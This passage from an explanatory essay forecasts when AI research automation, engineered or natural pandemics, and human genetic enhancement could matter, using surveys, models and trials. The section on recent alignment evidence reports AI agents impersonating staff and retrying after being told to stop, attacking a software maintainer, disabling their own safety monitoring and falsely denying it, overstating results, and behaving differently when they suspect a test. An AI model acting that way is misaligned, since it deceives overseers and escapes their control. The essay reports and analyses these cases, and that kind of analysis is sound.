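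Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimates that uplift is now 2, that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20, and that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 (about 4.25) doublings, or about 21 months. The table repeats the calculation with other starting points that the project discusses.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Basis | Doubling time | Automated coder |
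|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Lowest figure from a METR study | 5 months | Spring 2030 |
| 1.2 | Highest figure from the same study | 5 months | Spring 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | 5 months | Spring 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic's April survey of its own staff | 3.5 months | Spring 2027 |

METR believes its figures are too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part in the study. Anthropic's staff probably overestimate how much their own product helps them. The starting points differ enormously, but the dates span only three years, because steady doubling soon makes up for a low start. The forecast therefore depends far more on whether the doubling continues than on how useful AI is today.

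It may not continue. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, thinks unreliable or badly aligned models could become the bottleneck, which would slow the growth in uplift. But the full model allows the growth to speed up as AI contributes to AI research. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's August post quotes the result for Kokotajlo's uplift estimates as a median of October 2027, with an 80% range from November 2026 to May 2031.

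### How the dates have moved

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model forecast full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model had, which accompanied *AI 2027*, its scenario of a rapid path to superintelligence. Three months later, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reversed part of that delay, moving Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and his colleague Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

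Part of the reason was new data. METR had revised its measurements, and newly tested models had continued the fast trend, so both men shortened their estimates of the doubling time from five and a half months to four or four and a half. The rest was judgement. Kokotajlo had thought an automated coder would need to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person three years, but he lowered the task length to one year after seeing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

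In August the dates moved slightly earlier again. Kokotajlo became a little more confident because all three methods gave similar answers. But he had guessed the inputs to all three himself, and the forecasters acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing beliefs. Their check against *AI 2027* is more independent. They estimate that events are moving at 70 to 90% of the speed in the scenario. At 75% of that speed, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

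Lifland uses the same model and still expects it about two years later than Kokotajlo does. Writing for the AI Futures Project, he lists several model parameters to which they give different values. He guesses that their biggest difference outside the model is intuition. Kokotajlo feels that progress in coding agents leads to full automation in 2027 or perhaps 2028, while Lifland feels that it will take longer. Halstead's run of the model gave a 70% chance by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought these figures overconfident and lowered them to 60% and 80%.

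All these dates now assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, though the forecasters hope it won't. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes their proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research and requiring more openness from AI companies. According to the Institute for Progress, over 1,300 employees of those companies called in July for the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. If governments do this, the real dates will be later than forecast, even if the forecasters are right about the technology. The August update was still the group's latest in late November.

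### Other forecasts

An automated coder is only a step towards transformative AI. Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that matches top experts has also moved since Ord described it in March, when the median was 2030. Readers of the August update quote a median of November 2028 and a 23% chance by the end of 2027. Anthropic has predicted powerful AI even sooner, by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives that about a 6% chance. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Redwood nevertheless raised its estimate of the chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just below 30%.

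Metaculus's forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) is less clear. One reader gave the site's median as February 2033 on 4 September, more than two years later than the November 2030 median it has also shown this year. Forecasters may have changed their minds, or the two dates may refer to different definitions, since Metaculus runs more than one question about general AI.

Wider panels of experts expect AGI later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) in April and May. It defined AGI as a system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The panellists forecast when most of the panel would agree that such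 a system existed. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen by 2100, with a median date of 2050 if it did. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century moves the median to about 2057.

The experts may be underestimating the pace. Their median forecast for the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. But accuracy on short-term predictions is weak evidence of who is right in the long run. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later did about equally well.

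The wording of the question also has a large effect. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of all occupations, although a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats this 69-year gap as evidence that framing distorts such surveys. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of respondents to the newest survey of researchers favour slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI.

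| Forecaster | Event | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | November 2028 | 23% by end of 2027 |
| Metaculus, 2026 | General AI | 2030 or 2033 | Middle half 2028 to 2036, for the earlier median |
| Ord, March 2026 | Transformative AI | 2038 | 80% range 2029 to 2126 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI, if it comes by 2100 | 2047 | |
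| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI, if it comes by 2100 | 2050 | Middle half 2039 to 2065 |

Ord's is the only forecast in the table for the marker event itself. Kokotajlo's milestone would probably come before it, while the institute's experts had to predict when AI would meet a demanding standard and their colleagues would agree that it had. Ord's forecast is also broad enough to include most of the other forecasts, so it is the most useful for comparing AI with the other three problems.

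### How much AI research can AI do?

The early dates depend on AI speeding up its own development. Anthropic has reported that its Claude models write 80% of the code it adds to its software, and that each employee ships eight times as much code as 18 months earlier. Research would not speed up eightfold as a result, because researchers also choose experiments, wait for the results and interpret them.

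METR (2026) uses a standard economic formula to estimate the effect. Suppose research output is

Y = q_n^β × q_o^(1 − β),

where q_n is the amount of code, q_o is the amount of everything else researchers produce, and β is the share of their time that goes on coding. If code increases by a factor M and nothing else changes, output increases by M^β. With M = 8 and half of the time spent on coding, that is √8, or about 2.8. If coding took only 30% of the time, it would be 1.9. The true effect is larger if AI also helps with the other work, and smaller if much of the extra code isn't worth having.

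AI does seem to be getting good at part of the other work. In their October study *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed experiments and drew conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments so that differences in programming skill would not affect the result. Compared with the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts, the model was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

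Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, also from October, is much less encouraging about invention. Epoch asked two models to devise a training method as good as one that people had recently found, which the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models, which already knew about the method, did better but did not fully solve the task. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, by Kirgis and colleagues, reported something similar in July. Agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the original authors rejected both results.

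These findings are compatible. A model can choose the next experiment well without having an idea that makes a new line of experiments worthwhile. The findings also come from different models, and with efficiency doubling every three months, even a few months between models matters. Still, Epoch's test is closer to what a self-sustaining acceleration would need, and the models fell far short on it.

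Anthropic's own comparison shows a similar limit. When its researchers looked back at cases where they had taken a wrong direction, AI models judged that Claude Mythos would have suggested a better one 64% of the time. In cases where the researchers thought they had chosen well, the figure was only 20%.

Wiblin points out that a company that automated all its staff would still have to queue experiments on the same computer chips. He adds that research gets harder as it advances. One AI researcher told him that some work that took a year during the researcher's doctorate a decade ago would now take an afternoon, yet this gain had only kept overall progress roughly constant. Whether automation makes AI progress explode therefore depends partly on whether AI can find much more efficient algorithms without many large experiments.

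Evidence from the overall pace of progress is still inconclusive. Mythos, which Anthropic introduced in April, delivered roughly six months of progress in three. Progress returned to its earlier rate over the next two months, while Anthropic's staff were using the model heavily. Wiblin thinks its exceptional size is enough to explain the jump. But in November, *The Epoch Brief* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had beaten the earlier trend on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks.

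### Do present methods lack something?

In October 2025 many people in the industry thought AI agents needed a breakthrough before they could do real jobs. The usual candidate was continual learning, the ability to learn a job by doing it. The programmer Andrej Karpathy expected useful agents to take another decade. Two months later he tried new ones and said he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Developers had made no visible progress on continual learning, but they had trained larger models on more data with more practice, and the models had become reliable enough to finish long tasks.

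The stronger sceptical argument is that AI learns best from practice on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically. Developers have models attempt a problem many times and reinforce whatever works, so they need an automatic way to check the answer. Code and proofs are easy to check, but the success of a business plan may not become clear for years, and even then nobody can be sure which decisions helped. On this view, progress in mathematics and programming is weak evidence about most human work. Redwood Research expects an extreme split even within software. It predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete half of a set of large tasks that would take people years or decades, if they were easy to check and needed few new ideas. At 90% reliability, the equivalent tasks would take people only hours or days.

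Trials in real businesses support the sceptics. Andon Labs put an AI in charge of a café in Stockholm. The AI hired two baristas and arranged the electricity, but it forgot some food orders and bought 120 eggs that the café had no way to cook. The bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. In a benchmark called AA-Briefcase, which imitates a month of office work with thousands of untidy files, the best model in July met every requirement in about 3% of tasks.

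Defenders of early dates can reply that these are recent failures of systems that are improving quickly. A couple of years ago, the models would have lost track of what they were doing, but now one runs a café that serves coffee. Defenders can also point out that anyone who relied on any earlier claim about a missing ingredient would have underestimated the past year's progress. They can also argue that AI need not learn to run a café first, because if it can automate AI research, which is easier to check than most work, it might then find whatever is missing.

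Epoch's result makes that last answer the weakest at present. Wiblin notes that nobody has a good way to tell whether the gap between tidy and untidy tasks is closing. If it isn't, transformative AI could be decades away, even though AI already outperforms people at much of mathematics and programming. This uncertainty is a good reason to keep Ord's long tail, but not to shift the whole forecast to those later dates.

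### Alignment has to be ready first

Today, a company that finds a fault in an AI model can withdraw, retrain or restrict it, because the model can't prevent this. A misaligned system that was able to take over could prevent its own correction, so an alignment method developed a year too late may be useless. Researchers may also get only one chance to find out whether their method works on systems more capable than any they have tested.

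Some of this work takes only weeks or months, such as improving a company's monitoring or retraining a model to remove a particular fault. Foundational research takes longer, as does training people to do it. Ord estimates that even a book takes about five years to go from planning to reaching readers and having a real effect. Ten years ago he first heard Allan Dafoe propose a field called AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. International limits would also be slow to establish. The Institute for Progress wants the United States to prepare verification measures and develop guidelines with China, which means building technical tools and negotiating at the same time.

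The start-by date is the marker's date minus the lead time, and it depends on how much risk of being late one accepts. On Ord's forecast, there is a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2029, so a project that needs five years should have started in 2024 to have a 90% chance of being in time. For an even chance, it could start as late as 2033. If Kokotajlo's median of November 2028 were the median for transformative AI, the project would have needed to start by November 2023 to have an even chance.

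AI might shorten these lead times by doing alignment research itself, and AI companies are partly counting on this. But alignment is among the hardest work to check, because a misaligned system may behave well whenever it thinks someone is watching. Present training methods are weakest on work that is hard to check. The models in Epoch's test exaggerated their results on a problem with a measurable answer, and such exaggeration would be much harder to catch in alignment research.

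### Recent evidence on present methods

Developers can make models polite and helpful, and get them to refuse most dangerous requests. They are less successful at making agents respect limits during long tasks. The café's AI impersonated an Andon Labs employee to apply for an alcohol licence. After its operators told it to stop, it tried again under another employee's name. In the summer, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

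The UK AI Security Institute examined a more serious case in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. During a test in July, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards and given it internet access. When it later replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real person with no part in the test did not reduce the rate of attacks, although the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful.

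Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario, but they also said more often that they were being tested. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the drop came from better aims and how much from better detection of tests. This problem affects every attempt to measure alignment by observing behaviour, and it grows as models become more capable.

In October OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had twice treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one of them had then falsely denied it. ABC News reports in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that the company thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

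None of these systems was trying to take over the world, as far as anyone knows, and people noticed what they had done. The incidents are less a sign of imminent danger than evidence that alignment methods are still unreliable. Companies that spend heavily on alignment can't yet reliably keep an agent within its instructions, or always explain why it didn't follow them. If an agent were capable of taking over, a single failure of this kind could be enough for it to do so.

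### Estimates of catastrophe

In the 2023 survey, researchers also estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% from 1,321 answers. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large estimates.

Several prominent researchers gave estimates far above that median in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade (Zeteo, *The AI Apocalypse?*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years above 10% (Tom's Hardware, *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*), though he considers current models low-risk, according to the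 Center for AI Safety's September newsletter. Paul Christiano, another leading alignment researcher, gave no number but saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026).

*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50%, with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Williams's figure is equivalent to a constant annual risk of about 33%, compared with roughly 1% a year for a 10% risk over ten years.

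The people who speak out after resigning are not a random sample of researchers, and audiences at events on AI risk also select themselves. Before one public event at Harvard, attendees gave a mean of 50.5% on a question similar to the one in the 2023 survey. Forecasts also differ in the outcomes they cover and the conditions attached. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 5% chance that, by 2050, AI would kill over a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, if progress up to 2030 is rapid.

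An estimate of risk by a given date also combines beliefs about when AI will arrive and whether alignment will fail. Interpolating Ord's forecast as before gives about a 45% chance of transformative AI within ten years. Someone who accepts that forecast and puts the ten-year risk of extinction at 10% must think that transformative AI has a 22% chance of killing everyone if it comes in that period. Someone who gives the same 10% but is 90% sure that it will come in that period must think the chance is only 11%. Either could halve their estimate by deciding that AI will arrive later, without becoming more hopeful about alignment.

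## When could a biological catastrophe happen?

A severe epidemic requires no new technology and could begin next month, so the useful question is how the yearly chance will change. That depends on where the epidemic comes from. Natural pandemics occur at a roughly steady rate. Laboratory accidents become more likely as more people do risky research, and deliberate attacks become more likely as they take less skill and money. Mirror life, meaning hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in all known living things, poses almost no risk until someone can make it, and possibly an enormous risk afterwards.

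### Natural pandemics

*Pandemic Risk Management for Public Health Care Schemes* puts the recorded frequency of pandemics at one to five per century, with an average of three. The rate rose from about two per century in earlier times to about four per century over the past 300 years, though better records may explain part of the rise.

Most pandemics kill far less than a tenth of humanity, the marker for a biological catastrophe. *Pandemic risk* counts six since the 1700s that each killed 0.03% to 0.08% of the world's population. COVID-19 killed a larger share, and the 1918 influenza killed a much larger one, perhaps 50 million of the 1.8 billion people then alive.

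Severe pandemics are too rare for past cases to give a reliable estimate of their frequency, so insurers use simulations. Modellers estimate how often a disease will cross from animals to people and how far it will then spread, and they run the model many times. *Global health 2050* describes work by Madhav and colleagues, who simulated tens of thousands of possible respiratory pandemics in this way. In one exercise for the insurance industry, modellers estimated the chance of an influenza outbreak on the scale of 1918 at 0.5% to 1% a year, which comes to 22% to 40% over fifty years.

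A repeat of 1918 would still kill less than a third of the tenth of humanity needed for the marker. The plague of the fourteenth century killed 75 to 200 million of about 475 million people, or between 16% and 42% of humanity, according to *Global surveillance, travel, and trade during a pandemic*. The plague that broke out in the Roman Empire in 541 may also have killed a tenth, as may the epidemics that followed Columbus to the Americas. *The Role of Indigenous Epidemic Folk Stories in Shaping Adaptive Disease-Related Behaviors* puts the death rate among Indigenous people there at 90%, although those deaths took a century and conquest contributed to them.

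One to three such events in 2,000 years gives a yearly rate of 0.05% to 0.15%, or 2.5% to 7% over fifty years. These figures are probably too high for today, since antibiotics now cure plague and no large population is as isolated as the people of the Americas were in 1492. But air travel raises the risk by giving people less time to react.

### Laboratory accidents

The yearly risk from accidents is roughly the number of laboratories doing dangerous work, times the chance that each one releases a disease that year, times the chance that a release starts an epidemic. With invented figures of 50 laboratories, a 1 in 500 chance of a release and a 1 in 50 chance that it spreads, the risk is 0.2% a year. Doubling the number of laboratories doubles the risk unless they also become safer.

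Past accidents offer a rough check. Researchers caught SARS in several laboratories after the 2003 outbreak, and those infections spread very little. The worst suspected accident was in 1977, when an influenza strain that had disappeared about twenty years earlier returned almost unchanged. By a common estimate, it killed 700,000 people. Many virologists suspect that it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, because it would have mutated if it had been spreading in nature during those years.

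One such event in about 75 years of modern virology implies a rate of 1.3% a year for accidents that kill more than 100,000 people. This is weak evidence, because it rests on a single event whose origin is unproven. The origin of COVID-19 is also disputed. If it came from a laboratory, the rate doubles, and COVID-19 was the worst such accident on record, about thirty times as deadly as the earlier event.

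### Deliberate attack

No deliberate attack in modern times has started a pandemic, so researchers have no past rate to extend and have asked experts for estimates instead. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They also said how their estimates would change if large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, reached any of 13 levels of ability, and if governments and companies adopted safeguards.

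| Situation | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No conditions | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a particular known virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards in the last row, AI companies would stop users from getting round their models' restrictions, and the law would require sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. The experts thought these measures would remove nearly all of the added risk.

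Most of the experts expected AI to reach such abilities between 2030 and 2040, but OpenAI's o3 model had matched the virologists by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' conditional forecasts would now put the risk near 1.5%. But *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports a later survey by Parry, Williams and colleagues for the same institute, in which 77 forecasters again gave a median of 0.3% for 2028. The event was even broader this time, since it included epidemics that did $1 trillion of damage, whether from an attack or an accident.

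The comparison is imperfect because the two panels had different members, but it suggests that experts were more alarmed by the prospect of a model passing the virology test than they were once one had passed it. The middle half of the second panel's estimates spanned a 200-fold range, from 0.005% to 1%. Even 1% is below the 1.3% from the accident record, so most of that panel must doubt that a laboratory caused the 1977 epidemic, or believe that laboratories have become much safer.

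The marker epidemic would kill 8,000 times as many people as the survey's threshold, so none of these figures is its probability. Suppose, as a guess, that one in twenty human-caused epidemics grew that large. A yearly risk of 0.3% would then imply a 0.015% yearly risk of the marker epidemic, or 0.7% over fifty years. A yearly risk of 1.5% would imply 0.075%, or nearly 4% over fifty years, about as high as the estimate for natural pandemics.

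### Can AI teach a novice to work in a laboratory?

The estimates depend heavily on whether AI can turn an untrained person into a capable attacker. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this so far. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the models' safety filters off. For eight weeks the participants worked without guidance on tasks that stood in for the steps of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

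With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers calculated that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. A pooled analysis estimated the typical improvement at 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 (AI makes things worse) to 2.6. Participants in both groups said YouTube had helped them more than any single AI model.

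The result surprised the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues. Their median forecast was that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it. The virologists among them were the least accurate, forecasting 30% and 40%. After learning the result, the forecasters lowered their median probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a future trial found that AI improved success fivefold.

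That trial tested models that are now more than a year old. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. About half of the AI users who attempted one of the tasks followed a plan that could not have worked, and the models had often given wrong advice. Poor lab technique therefore explains less of the failure than it first seemed to. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and they cope better with badly worded questions.

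Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on attackers' lack of laboratory experience. Like Rodriguez and colleagues, they write for SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent engineered pandemics. Their argument is plausible, but only a new trial with current models could show whether novices now succeed.

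AI helps novices far more when the work is done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets that experts had attempted. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the models' best performance.

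### Does AI help people who are already experts?

Experts might gain more from AI than novices, because a trained biologist can recognise bad advice and already has the practical skills. The published evidence covers planning more than laboratory work. In April 2026 Anthropic compared PhD-level biologists who had AI models with others who had only the internet. Those with AI scored 0.64 out of 1 on average and the others 0.37, although even the best plans were not fully workable.

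Anthropic uses two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help someone with a basic technical education produce a known weapon. It crosses the second if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, treats the model as having crossed the first threshold but not the second.

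The biologists who tested Mythos 5.1 gave it a median score of 2 out of 4, the score for saving an expert meaningful time. No expert has yet rated any of the company's models as equal to a world leader in the field. Mythos 5.1 rarely produced new ideas, and some of its figures were guesses. It presented optimistic plans and revised them only when someone objected. Users who knew enough to challenge it caught more of its errors, which supports the view that experts gain more than novices.

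A less reassuring result comes from an exercise in which five biologists, each paired with a specialist in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. The two teams with specialists in plant disease scored only slightly higher than the three without, and the best team of non-specialists beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. If AI can help non-specialists nearly match specialists at defence, it could presumably do the same for attackers.

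In November Anthropic concluded that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, was also below the second threshold. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with that decision but criticised how the company reached it. Scores rise with each model, and Anthropic does not explain what score would cross the threshold. He doubts that the method would give advance warning of the model that overcomes the present weaknesses. The company is also judging its own product, though it has been willing to reach unwelcome conclusions. For example, Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities available nowhere else.

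*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Reuel, Casper and colleagues, 2024) criticised this line of research, arguing that any claim that AI increases biological risk needs both a sound account of how it would do so and a reliable way to test that account. Trials since then have improved the testing, but they provide much less evidence about who would attempt an attack or what usually stops them.

*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic disrupted five cases between December and August in which users' research might have supported biological weapons. The company could not establish what the users intended and did not think its models had brought an attack close, but it concluded that researchers linked to hostile states routinely evade its access controls. Such researchers already have laboratories and training, so we can learn little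 about them from trials with novices.

### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. All known life uses left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed sugars in its DNA. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by molecular shape, so they might fail to detect it, and the viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might be unable to attack it.

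In 2024 Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota and a large group of colleagues, some of whom had once worked towards making mirror life, warned that nobody should create it. *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, by McCarty and Moorhouse, summarises the 300-page technical report behind the warning. Mirror bacteria could spread across the world, cause fatal infections in people and drive vulnerable plants and animals to extinction. Nobody can be sure of this without making the organism, and by then it might be too late to prevent the harm.

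Adamala and colleagues thought the ability to make mirror life was probably at least a decade away and would require large investments. *Mirror life* (2025), a presentation to the US National Academies, gave a range of 10 to 30 years, which means 2035 to 2055. *Biological risk from the mirror world* argues that the technology is several decades away at the present pace, unless AI or something else speeds up biology, and that even a massive effort would take a decade.

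The yearly risk from mirror organisms is therefore close to zero until at least the mid-2030s. After that, it depends mainly on whether anyone chooses to build one, which historical rates can't predict. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, the scientists who warned about mirror organisms believe that no researchers are now actively trying. But researchers still work on individual mirror molecules, partly because some might make good medicines, and Think Global Health notes that this work has advanced. The molecules can't reproduce, so they aren't dangerous in the same way, but each advance in making them brings a complete mirror cell a little closer.

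### Why extinction is much less likely than catastrophe

An epidemic would cause extinction only if it killed everyone or left too few people to repopulate the world. A disease that killed 99% of humanity would leave 80 million people, and one that killed 99.99% would still leave 800,000, which is more than enough if they could find one another and grow food.

Epidemics also tend to run out of people to infect. In the simplest mathematical model, where everyone mixes freely and nobody changes their behaviour, the share *z* of people who eventually catch a disease satisfies

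*z* = 1 − e^(−*Rz*),

where *R* is the number of people each case infects at the start. If *R* is 3, about 94% of people catch the disease and the other 6%, nearly 500 million, never do. In reality more would escape, because frightened people stay at home and some already live on remote islands. Some of those infected would survive too, since people's immune systems differ.

Humanity's age is also evidence that natural diseases are unlikely to wipe it out in any given century. People have existed for around 3,000 centuries. If natural disease had even a 1 in 300 chance of wiping them out in each century, the chance of lasting this long would be about 1 in 22,000. This argument does not apply to engineered diseases, which are too new to have a record. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics and 1 in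 30 for engineered ones.

Ord's second figure, 1 in 30 per century, is hard to reconcile with the surveys. Spread evenly, it is about 0.034% a year. The median forecast for a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths is only 0.2% to 0.3% a year, so at least one such epidemic in nine would have to end in existential catastrophe, which seems far too many. Ord's estimate could still be right if the danger grows a great deal after 2028, as he would expect as the technology spreads. Otherwise, he and the forecasters disagree.

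Mirror life is the main exception to these arguments. It could infect people without passing from person to person, so isolation would give little protection. It could also destroy crops and ecosystems. An ordinary epidemic might still do permanent damage if it brought down the institutions that survivors depend on.

### How long defences take to build

Some defences only work if people prepare them before an outbreak, while others can begin after it starts. The lead times below are rough judgements based on past programmes.

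| Defence | Lead time | Present state |
|---|---|---|
| Checking DNA orders | 1 to 3 years, mostly to pass and enforce laws | Many sellers check voluntarily, but others need not |
| Early detection | 2 to 5 years for a national network | Some cities and airports test wastewater, mostly for known diseases |
| Protective equipment | Months to fill a stockpile, 1 to 3 years to add factories | Good reusable masks exist, but few countries store enough for essential workers |
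| Air disinfection | 5 to 10 years to equip public buildings | Filters are widely available, while germ-killing ultraviolet lamps are still rare |
| Vaccines | Under a year for COVID-19, plus another year or more to reach most people | Governments have backed a target of 100 days for future vaccines |

DNA checks are the cheapest of these and could begin soonest, since the software already exists. But a buyer who fails one company's check can try another company that does none. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points to gaps in both DNA screening and the US federal rules for risky research. The checks also have to keep improving, because Anthropic found in its September tests that its models could design orders that got past some screening criteria, though not reliably. Similarly, the restrictions AI companies place on their own models don't cover models that anyone can download and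 modify.

Early detection matters because epidemics grow exponentially. If cases double every five days, finding an outbreak twenty days sooner means facing one-sixteenth as many cases. Vaccines can't be the only defence for the same reason. At that rate, one case would become 8 billion in 33 doublings, or about five and a half months. Real epidemics slow down well before that, but a vaccine that took eleven months would still arrive after the worst was over. One that took 100 days would arrive in time only if factories could then produce billions of doses within weeks.

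Masks and clean air can fill the gap because they work against almost any airborne disease, including new ones. They help as much in an accident or natural pandemic as in an attack, so planners don't need to know which will come first. But someone has to pay for them years before they are needed. A country that starts buying masks during a pandemic has to compete with other countries for the same few factories, as many did in 2020.

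An epidemic could begin at any time, so the start-by date for all of these defences has already passed. If a set of defences would halve a 0.2% yearly risk of an epidemic with over 100,000 deaths, each year of delay adds a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of one. The start-by date for preventing mirror life is still in the future. If mirror life could plausibly be made as early as 2035, and an international agreement against making it would take five years to negotiate and enforce, governments need to begin by 2030.

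## How soon could human genetic enhancement matter?

Genetic enhancement would take decades to affect society because enhanced children must first grow up, whereas a new disease can spread around the world in weeks. The marker event for enhancement is the first sizeable group of strongly enhanced people reaching working age. That comes at least two decades after a strong method is ready, and in 2026 parents can buy only a weak one.

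### Choosing among embryos

Parents choose among embryos through in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise eggs in a laboratory and place an embryo in the womb. A clinic typically collects 10 to 20 eggs, and a few of the embryos survive to the fifth or sixth day, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026). Staff can then take a few cells from each and read their DNA. Clinics have long done this to find single-gene diseases, and the test for those usually gives a clear answer, whereas a polygenic score gives only odds.

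American start-ups including Genomic Prediction, Herasight and Nucleus Genomics sell such scores. Nucleus screens for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and also predicts height, body mass index and intelligence, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026). US federal law does not restrict which traits parents may select for, while Britain lets clinics test embryos only for conditions its regulator has approved. Professional organisations have called the start-ups' promises premature and reckless, according to Porneso's *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (2026).

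For IQ, a standard approximation of what selection can add is

expected gain ≈ M(n) × √(R²/2) × 15.

Here n is the number of embryos, and R² is the share of the variation in IQ across the population that the score predicts. M(n) is how many standard deviations above the mean the highest of n random draws from a bell curve lies, on average. The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ scores, and it converts the result into IQ points. R² is halved because only about half of the genetic variation in a population occurs among children of the same couple. The other half lies between families, so parents can't select on it.

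For ten embryos, M(n) is 1.54. If R² is 0.10, the gain over a randomly chosen embryo is 1.54 × √0.05 × 15, or about 5 points.

| Embryos | R² = 0.05 | R² = 0.10 | R² = 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 5.2 points |
| 5 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 9.4 |
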